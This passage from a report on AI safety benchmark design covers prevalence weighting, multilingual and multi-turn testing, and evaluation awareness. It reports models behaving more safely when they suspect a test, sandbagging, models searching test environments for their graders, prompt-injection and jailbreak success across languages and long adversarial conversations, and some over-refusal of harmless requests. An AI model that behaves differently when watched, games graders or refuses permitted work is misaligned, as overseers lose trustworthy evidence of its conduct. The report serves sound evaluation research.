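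| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

Two of these results differ from the published ones. Yu and colleagues print 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but their formula gives

$$0.194 \times 0.0079 \approx 0.0015 \qquad\qquad 0.152 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.0090$$

Swapping the two prevalences gives the printed values. The paper's appendix matches the corrected order, with exposure to sexual content well above exposure to violence.

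On a benchmark with equal numbers of prompts in the four categories, Haiku would fail to refuse 10.4% of them. Weighting the categories by prevalence raises the figure to 15.4%, because Haiku refuses relatively rarely in the most common category.

If testers instead drew prompts in proportion to real use, they would learn little about rare hazards. At WildChat's rates, about six requests in a random sample of 12,000 would concern self-harm. Collecting equal numbers of prompts per hazard is therefore sensible, provided that testers apply the weights before they report an average.

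The calculation corrects for the mix of categories, but it assumes that within each category a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses a benchmark's prompts. A benchmark's prompts about sexual content may be blunt and clearly forbidden, while users may mostly ask for mild romantic fiction. The formula also treats every unrefused request as a failure. If a user mentions self-harm, a supportive answer is usually better than a refusal, so the 11 per million may include good replies. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users may differ from those of any particular product.

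Some of the results do not depend much on these assumptions, because each figure is limited by how common that type of request is. If Haiku complied with every request about self-harm, the total would be only 500 per million. If it complied with every request about violence, the total would be 7,900 per million, which is still less than the estimate for sexual content. This ranking reflects only frequency, and a single useful answer about planning an attack could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

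Yu and colleagues' second example, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios, also accounts for severity and number of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave substandard replies in 12.5% of cases. The estimated total harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation assigns ChatGPT 59% of users and Claude 3%. A health agency could use that estimate to decide which company to contact first, but it wouldn't help a parent choose between the two chatbots, because a chatbot isn't more dangerous to one teenager when more teenagers use it.

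### Recognising a test

ANIMA, a benchmark of how models treat animal welfare, includes a question from a user planning a trip to Thailand who cannot decide between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. The designers left out any mention of animal welfare so that the question would resemble an ordinary request. But a real tourist would probably ask in the middle of a longer conversation about travel plans, and most people who write about treks and sanctuaries together are animal advocates. DeepSeek V3's written reasoning began with the statement that the user probably wanted help with an ethical choice.

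That remark shows that the model recognised an ethical topic, but not necessarily that it recognised a test. If it recognised only the topic, a real tourist who typed the same question would get the same answer, and the score would be accurate for such tourists. The score could still fail to predict what the model does in other situations. In TAC, a newer benchmark in which an agent books holiday activities, models that had advised against the elephant trek went on to book it.

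Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts tests of what a model chooses to do more than tests of what it can do. A model cannot solve a physics problem merely by recognising it as an exam question, but recognising a test of honesty may be enough for it to give the answer the testers want. Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing for policymakers, describes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on such a test.

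### How researchers measure awareness

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) describes three ways to measure evaluation awareness. Researchers can ask the model whether an interaction was a test, but the question may prompt the suspicion. They can have a judge model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this misses any recognition the model does not write down. They can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, but this is hard to validate because nobody knows for certain which prompts the model recognised as tests.

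Asking a model whether it is being tested can show the opposite trend from counting its unprompted remarks about testing. The UK AI Security Institute compared two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that the share of tests the model identified when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who tracked only the unprompted remarks would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which the institute has since studied both whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so.

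Models' internal activity suggests that they may recognise tests more often than their replies show. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose weights anyone can download, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real conversations. At the best layer of each model, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the probe's scores barely correlated with the judge's. The models may have recognised many tests without saying so, or the probe may have picked up other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

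To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. They applied ten probes and two other kinds of internal measurement to the model's activity before it wrote the symbol. None reliably predicted which answers would contain it. The researchers had fitted these tools to the model before this training, which may have made prediction harder, but the result is a reason for caution about any figure based on internal activity.

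A model can also write that it is being tested when it is not. Before its special training, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a possible evaluation in 14% of its replies to HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests, and in 9.5% of its replies to real messages from WildChat. Some of the WildChat users may have been testing the chatbot, but the 9.5% rate still makes the 14% less striking.

### Rates in recent models

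Subject to these uncertainties, most reported rates have risen. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Some models searched their test environment for the program that would grade them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests 10% to 15% of the time in Anthropic's audits, against 1% to 3% for earlier models. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

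Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness in its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's report, internal activity suggested that the model had considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioural tests. The researchers saw no awareness in 83% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and clear awareness in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, the model wrote nothing about a possible test. The rate per conversation is higher because a conversation has many turns, and one turn with signs of awareness is enough for the conversation to count.

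Test awareness has already made at least one outside assessment inconclusive. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo tested two early versions of the model in January 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo thought its results provided little evidence. The UK institute's 2.3% rate of unprompted remarks was for a model of the same name. Apollo's use of early versions may explain part of the difference, but the rate probably also depends on the test.

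### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A test score is still sound if the model recognises the test but behaves as usual. The most detailed evidence that recognition can affect behaviour comes from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026). Zhuang and Aranguri selected 55 harmful prompts that often led Qwen3-32B to write about tests, and collected 500 replies to each. The model refused in 34.7% of replies where its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% where its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% where its reasoning suggested a safety test.

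The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, ten points above the rate for replies that did not mention a test. Awareness of being tested may not have caused the whole gap, because the prompts that most resemble safety tests may also be ones the model would refuse anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about tests into reasoning that had none, and 10 of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the predicted direction. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because they had chosen prompts that produced high awareness in the model.

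Experiments on other models gave similar results. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness from models' reasoning led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that researchers at the AI company Goodfire and the UK institute found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often, which inflates their safety scores.

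The effect is not universal. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. They also cite an experiment in which strengthening or weakening awareness changed behaviour in different directions in different models. One plausible reason is that a model may conclude that complying with a request will hurt nobody if the request is only an exercise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it. A high recognition rate therefore means that a safety score could be wrong, but it doesn't measure the size of the error.

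When awareness of being tested makes a model more cautious, bad results are more informative than good ones. A model that sabotages a task after noting that it may be in a test would probably also do so if it didn't suspect a test.

Testers who want to make their prompts harder to recognise as tests might gain more by choosing tasks that someone would really assign than by adding realistic detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied scenarios in which agents have an opportunity to misbehave. The models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surroundings were. It disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed system prompt instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking.

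### Published and private prompts

Published prompts can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and discussions of how tests work may do the same. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them, even when they never mention a test. Criticism of a test question can add to the problem by putting the question online next to an explanation of what the testers were looking for.

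The usual way to protect against memorised answers is to keep the prompts private, as AILuminate and Gray Swan do, but a model can still recognise a new prompt in a familiar style. Privacy is also incomplete when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testers have to send their prompts there.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts resemble real requests, whether many are near-duplicates, and whether the judge scored the replies correctly. Readers can correct the table by Yu and colleagues because it shows the refusal rates and prevalences beside the results. If a benchmark reports only a final score, a similar error could go unnoticed for years.

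A publisher can reduce this drawback by releasing some of the prompts, as AILuminate does with its practice set. If the two sets are equally hard, a model trained on the practice prompts should score higher on them than on the hidden ones, and the gap would reveal the training. A publisher could also release hidden prompts after retiring them, so that outsiders can check old scores. However, the replacements may be easier or harder, so old and new scores are comparable only if the publisher runs some of the same models on both sets. After a developer withdraws an older model, only the developer can still run it.

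## Fixed languages

Most AI safety research covers only English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, more than 90% of which covered only English. Safety training is also mostly in English. If it does not carry over to other languages, a model's score on an English test is poor evidence of how safely it responds to users who write in Swahili.

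In 2023, safeguards that worked in English often failed in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts how Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts that year into low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found smaller gaps, and some models are now less safe in English.

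### Four ways to choose the language

| Design | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Nothing beyond the original prompts | Any difference in behaviour between languages |
| Machine translation | Little, unless people check the result | Meaning that the software loses or alters |
| Human translation | Bilingual translators for every language | Harms that are not on the English list |
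| Prompts by native speakers about local harms | Local writers and reviewers for every country | Like-for-like comparison, because each country has different prompts |

Machine translation is harder for safety prompts than for ordinary text, because a language model may refuse to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided refusals by replacing the harmful words with a label such as "illicit substance", translating the harmless remainder, and replacing the label with words in the new language. They turned 200 English requests into 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts in 60 languages.

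Human translators also make mistakes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts from MultiJail, a benchmark supposedly translated by native speakers. They found notable faults in 11% of the prompts. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine.

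Even a perfect translation of an English test cannot add harms that its writers never considered. Choi and colleagues' benchmark includes a Korean prompt on how to forge a property record to steal tenants' *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Koreans pay instead of monthly rent. It also tests for local taboos, such as whether a model recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death. Language models drafted the prompts, and two native speakers per country, each with at least 15 years' residence, chose among the drafts. Tests on weapons or hacking need reviewers with technical expertise as well as native fluency, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that export-control law may restrict who can read the prompts.

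### The same request in different languages

Zhang and colleagues sent MultiJail's 315 requests, each in ten languages, to 16 commercial models. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten replies per prompt from each, or 1.9 million replies in all. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 result would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, failed most in English. Grok's unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

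Those 22 configurations come from only a few model families, so they are better evidence about particular developers than about models in general. But the pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, including eight GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern before.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) compared English with Hausa, a major West African language. Its 60 requests covered local harms, such as "Yahoo-Yahoo" online fraud and home-made "Dane guns", and native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. Each request appeared in four time framings, including past and future, which gave 240 replies per model in each language and 1,440 in total.

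| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Hausa | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6% | 69.2% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6% | 72.1% | −2.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.9% | 55.4% | −7.5 |

Of the three models, only GPT-5.1 shows the effect in the expected direction. Chance could explain Gemini's change and perhaps Claude's, but probably not GPT-5.1's. Pooling the models almost hides the effect, because the overall unsafe rate rises by just 1.5 points. The paper also counts only 18 cases in which GPT-5.1 was safe in English and unsafe in Hausa, but there must be at least 35, because the model's safe replies fell from 109 to 74.

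The size of the gap also depended on the tense of the requests. In the present tense, GPT-5.1's unsafe rate rose from 38.3% in English to 70.0% in Hausa. In the past tense, it rose only from 83.3% to 85.0%, so a tester who used only past-tense prompts would have seen little difference between the languages.

Said and Sani suggest that Claude was safer in Hausa because uncertainty about the language made it more cautious. Alternatively, a model may give a harmless reply because it has not understood the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of replies. Removing those replies changed Grok's rates by less than one point, so incomprehension does not explain why Grok was safer outside English.

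Poor command of the language may explain more of the apparent safety of weaker models than of stronger ones. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models that they class as local, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. The less often attacks succeeded against a model, the more of these replies it tended to give (a correlation of −0.81). A benchmark that scores every harmless reply as safe would give these models higher scores for failing to answer, and their scores could fall as their command of the language improved.

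### Joint tests by national institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, some from AILuminate, and native speakers checked the translations and rated the replies.

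The raters accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over the languages. Both models were usually somewhat safer in English, and no language scored more than about 10 to 15 points lower. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The gap was largest for prompt injections, messages that try to make a model break its standing instructions. In the Japanese team's tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. Against the other model, they succeeded 23% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese. Since most languages had a single run and few raters, smaller gaps may be due to chance.

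The institutes cared more about method than about scores. The speakers of each language found problems that an English-speaking tester would probably have missed. The Cantonese rater judged replies by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe that copyright was no longer a request for anything illegal. In one Japanese test, 62% of the replies were in English. In Farsi, models often explained themselves before refusing, perhaps because a blunt refusal is impolite. The judge model tended to miss refusals that did not come at the start of a reply. It also failed to recognise a Kiswahili refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

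Human reviewers were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading. The Korean team recommended using several grades of harm instead of a yes-or-no label. The Japanese team recommended hiding the judge model's verdict from human raters, who had been able to see it. In their next joint test, which was on agents, the institutes used two judge models and translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

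### Whether the model or the judge failed

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 to the 375 machine translations of those prompts into five other languages. A small judge model scored the replies, and no speaker of those languages checked the translated prompts or the scores, so the cause of the gap is still unknown. The model may be less safe in these languages, the translations may have changed the requests, or the judge may have scored the replies incorrectly.

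In the institutes' tests, human raters and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese replies, more than in any other language. On the Japanese AILuminate prompts, the raters found 81 of one model's 400 replies unacceptable, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the other model, the raters found 30 unacceptable, and the judge flagged 11. The judge never flagged a reply that the raters accepted. In many of the disagreements across languages, a model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help.

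If *p* is the true unsafe-response rate, *s* the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

For the first model, *p* is 81/400, or 20.25%, *s* is 41/81, or about 51%, and *f* is zero, so the measured rate is 10.25%. If the same model had a true rate of 20.25% in English and the judge made no errors there, it would seem twice as safe in Japanese. A tester cannot correct the Japanese rates by doubling them all, because the judge caught a smaller share of the second model's unsafe replies (37%).

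A bilingual reviewer can separate the possible causes by checking a sample in a fixed order:

1. Read the translated prompt beside the original. If the harmful meaning has gone, the fault lies in the prompt, and the reply says little about the model's safety.
2. Rate the reply without seeing the judge's verdict. If it is harmful and the English reply to the same request is safe, the model behaved differently in the two languages.
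3. Compare that rating with the judge's verdict. Any difference is a disagreement about scoring, which a second reviewer can help to settle.

The sample has to include replies that the judge passed. Rechecking only the Japanese replies that the judge had flagged would have turned up no errors. At a minute per reply, checking 400 replies takes under seven hours for each model and language. Yet most researchers who use judge models still validate them only in English, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

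Statistics can help reviewers decide which prompts to read first. Zhang and colleagues model the chance that model *j* replies safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and the remaining difficulty of that prompt in that language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. A large τ means that a prompt draws more unsafe verdicts in one language than expected given the model and the language.

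Among the 50 largest values of τ, the researchers found six severe mistranslations. One was the "warm a car" prompt, for which 57% of the Bengali replies counted as unsafe. Overall, though, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers also reviewed 30 flawlessly translated prompts with extreme τ values and saw a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a request for someone's US Social Security number.

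Developers often add filters that screen messages before or after the model handles them. These filters may work worse in some languages, so a product can also fail where its model does not. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

### Mixed languages and dialects

Translating a benchmark into ten languages still leaves out people who use two languages in one message. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 experiment in which mixed-language prompts led to unsafe behaviour more often than English ones. But Zhou and colleagues found that mixing English and Chinese had no consistent effect on average rates. The choice of languages may explain the difference, since models are trained on a great deal of Chinese.

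Languages also mix when a user writes in one and the model reads a web page in another. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave models harmful requests in English and web pages in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. Among closed-weight models, the refusal rate fell from 49.1% with English pages to 43.2% with translated ones. Among small open models, it fell from 21.6% to 14.1%. It rose slightly among larger open models, but their two sets of runs had different limits and are hard to compare.

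Translators also have to choose a variety of each language. Said and Sani used standard Hausa and expect models to do worse with the street Hausa that real attackers would write. They did not test this. Less familiar language might instead make some models more cautious, since two of their three models had lower unsafe rates in Hausa than in English. The institutes' Farsi prompts were formal, although people may chat informally. Cantonese has no standard spelling.

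### Whether translation is good enough for ranking

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on the 200 original English requests, on translations into up to 60 languages, and on localised versions that include a local group, place or event. The table gives the unsafe-response rates, which can be used to check whether a translated test at least ranks models correctly.

| Model | English | Translated | Localised |
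|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |

The models' ranking in English poorly predicts their ranking in the other columns. Olmo ties for safest in English but is the least safe in translation, while Llama rises from last place to fifth. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is about 0.3 between the English and translated rates but 0.9 between the translated and localised rates. On a second set of 500 requests, the figures are about 0.8 and 0.95. The translated versions also vary the harmful details, so the first two columns differ in more than language.

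The localised column gives only limited support for translation. Its prompts are English requests with local details substituted, so they can't show how models handle harms missing from the English list. Low rates may also reflect a general reluctance to answer. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the supposedly harmless counterparts of these requests, although native speakers thought many of those counterparts still looked harmful.

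Choi and colleagues' prompts cover local harms, and the models rank differently on the American and Korean sets. With the American prompts, attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 40.4% against GPT-5.4. With the Korean prompts, they succeeded 74.2% of the time against Gemini and 45.3% against GPT-5.4. A company that used the American results to choose between these models for Korean customers would have picked Gemini, which failed more often on the Korean prompts. Choi and colleagues changed the language and the harms together, so a test that was only translated into Korean might also have revealed the reversal.

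## Fixed turn structure

AILuminate and most other safety benchmarks are single-turn tests, but chatbot users often send many messages in one conversation. A single-turn score applies to these longer conversations only if the earlier messages don't affect how safely the model answers.

### What a single message leaves out

The same request can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before it. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cuts up raw chicken on a board and later asks about slicing tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty. The right advice depends on whether the user has washed the board. A user with a harmful goal can also split it into steps that each look innocent.

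Risk can also build up as a user reveals more. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of Chinese teenagers' conversations, including one with a fan who sends paid gifts to a livestreamer. In the third message, the fan admits to borrowing from a classmate and secretly using family money. In the fourth, the fan says only that the stream starts again tonight and that they want to send more gifts. A model given only the fourth message would have little evidence of risk.

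An average score can hide failures in the middle of a conversation. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations of ten user messages each, in which people disclosed distress, pressed for advice and became attached to the chatbot. An automated judge scored every reply. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising a crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o's average for crisis recognition across all the scenarios was 8.4, which obscures that failure. Newer models have replaced both, but averaging their scores would hide the same kind of failure.

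The model's earlier replies stay in the text it processes on later turns, so partial help may make further help more likely. A real user also reads each reply before writing again, and may respond to a refusal by explaining, rephrasing, insisting or giving up.

### Replayed, scripted and adaptive conversations

| Design | Source of the earlier replies | What the user's next message depends on | Main weakness |
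|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | There are none | There is no next message | No history at all |
| Replayed history | Another model, recorded earlier | The recorded reply | Cannot show whether the tested model would have reached this point |
| Script | The tested model | Nothing, because the tester wrote it beforehand | The message may not fit the reply |
| Adaptive | The tested model | The tested model's last reply | Each model receives different messages |

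*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models by having them continue recorded conversations. People playing the user had held these conversations, each 3 to 10 turns long, with one of three chatbots. A careful model therefore had to continue from concessions it might never have made, and a careless one could benefit from another model's refusals.

Wang and colleagues scripted four user messages for each of their 100 conversations and kept the tested model's own replies in the history. They acknowledge that a conversation can become incoherent when a reply is not what they expected. For example, if a model answers the fan's confession by asking whether a parent knows about the money, the scripted fourth message ignores the question and announces more gifts. The test cannot show whether a good reply would have changed the fan's mind, or what a more determined user would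 have done after a weak one. Scripts may therefore make a model look safer than it is with manipulative users, who would exploit an opening, and less safe than it is with users who would have accepted advice.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) calls conversations with prepared user messages unnatural and shallow, but they are still common. According to *TurnFlow* (2026), most earlier benchmarks use fixed prompts, static transcripts or predetermined user paths.

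Adaptive tests usually rely on simulated users, which may or may not resemble real people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) sets objectives for particular turns but lets the simulated user word its messages to fit the tested model's replies. All models therefore face the same scenarios, though the wording varies. These conversations last at most six turns, and many other multi-turn tests are shorter. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three earlier multi-turn safety datasets, each averaging four turns.

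### A persistent user over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied much longer conversations. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, marked each reply as safe or unsafe.

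Salmani and Lewis number the messages by depth. The opening request is at depth 0, the tested model's replies are at odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages are at even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply, and depth 101 is the 51st.

For short conversations they explored every branch of a tree. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides continued in this way. The number of paths doubles at each depth, so by depth 11 a tree has

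$$2^{11} = 2{,}048 \text{ paths}$$

They built ten such trees for each model and request. A full tree to depth 101 would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ paths, so for long conversations they instead sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
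| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe share falls from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, and then to 31%. About 70% of the total fall therefore happens by the sixth reply. By the earlier formula for rereading, six exchanges require processing 21 units of text, and 51 exchanges require 1,326. A tester who stopped at six would have found most of the decline with about a sixtieth of the processing.

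The first column is less certain than the others. Each tree begins with only two replies, so each row has just 20 first replies from its ten trees. Even if all 20 are safe, the true unsafe rate could be as high as about 14%. The later falls are far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

The model's replies may have worsened because the simulated user became more aggressive, but the classifier's labels are evidence against this. The share of user messages it marked as safe generally rose, and stayed near or above half for much of the conversation after depths 30 to 40, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions in the conversation history make further ones more likely. They also warn that a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a mild follow-up question, and their experiment does not isolate the cause.

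Much of the early decline could occur even if the model's resistance never weakened. Suppose that a model has a constant 10% chance of giving in at each reply and never returns to refusing once it has given in. The share of unsafe replies at the sixth reply would be

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

which is close to the observed average of 51%. By the 51st reply it would be over 99%, whereas the observed figure is about 70%. So either the models sometimes recovered or some conversations were much harder to derail than others.

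Two requests are enough to show that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is. The models are modest by current standards, and no human checked the classifier, which may rate a reply more harshly when the surrounding conversation is hostile. Some of the "unsafe" medical replies may have been ordinary information that a doctor would also give. Each model also played the adversarial user in its own test, so more capable models faced more capable users, and the table can't be used to rank the three. The experiment did not test the harmful request after a long harmless conversation, so Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline to sustained persistence and do not claim that length alone causes it.

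The result is most useful as a stress test. It disproves the assumption that a model that refuses a request once will keep refusing it. It is a weak forecast because few users are likely to pursue one forbidden request for 50 more messages.

### Whether spreading a request over turns matters

The persistent user changes several things at once, including the length of the conversation, the pressure on the model and the replies already in the history. In DailySafe, Deng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by editing one earlier user message in each of 60 cases, so that a danger was either present or absent. In one case, the user is driving a vehicle either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high to a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. The final request, the images and the model's earlier replies were the same in both versions. The table shows how often four models advised the user to go ahead.

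| Model | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

The gaps of 64 to 72 points come from the edited message, since nothing else changed. In a single-turn test of the final request, the two versions would have been the same case. GPT-6 Sol approved about one dangerous plan in six, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not approve 29% of the safe ones. Without the safe versions as controls, a model that objected to everything would have had a perfect score.

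These models needed the earlier information, but not necessarily in separate turns. Deng and colleagues also put all the user's messages and images from each of DailySafe's 195 cases into one long request. Across 16 models, the average share of cases handled safely barely changed, from 57.4% to 56.2%. Individual models changed more, from a loss of 10.8 points for MiMo-V2.6-Flash to a gain of 6.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For ordinary tasks, a tester can therefore include the history in a single message and get a similar average from one reply per case, though not a reliable score for each model. The long request also removes the intermediate replies, in which a model could have made a mistake or given a warning.

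By contrast, *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that all three models tested produced more harmful replies when a harmful objective was spread over an adaptive conversation than when it was stated in full in one message. The user's behaviour probably explains much of the difference from DailySafe. DailySafe's users have innocent aims and follow a script, while the simulated user in the harm-amplification experiment could build on each reply and had several chances to succeed. The single message also put the whole harmful aim in plain view.

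### Whether single-turn rankings hold

Even if longer conversations make every model less safe, a single-turn test could still rank the models correctly. Wang and colleagues scored 13 open-weight models on 715 single-turn items and on their 100 scripted conversations. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, so single-turn results predicted much of the multi-turn order. But GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on the single-turn items to first on the conversations, DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth, and InternLM2.5-20B fell from first to third.

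Some of these moves may be due to chance, since the multi-turn scores come from only 100 conversations. The two parts of the benchmark also use different items, so comparing them does not measure the effect of adding turns.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by using the same 1,300 settings at every conversation length. Ten models played AI companions, and a simulated user pressed them towards harmful behaviour, such as manipulating or controlling the user. On average, 9.8% of conversations were unsafe at one exchange, 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

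The models rank similarly by unsafe rate at one exchange and at seven, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, but there are exceptions. At one exchange, MiniMax-M3 had the second-lowest unsafe rate, 2.6%, compared with 3.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At seven exchanges, MiniMax-M3's rate was 18.5% and Gemini's was 8.1%. A company that bought MiniMax-M3 based on the one-exchange result would have chosen the model that failed more than twice as often in the longer conversations.

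### What OpenAI reported about long conversations

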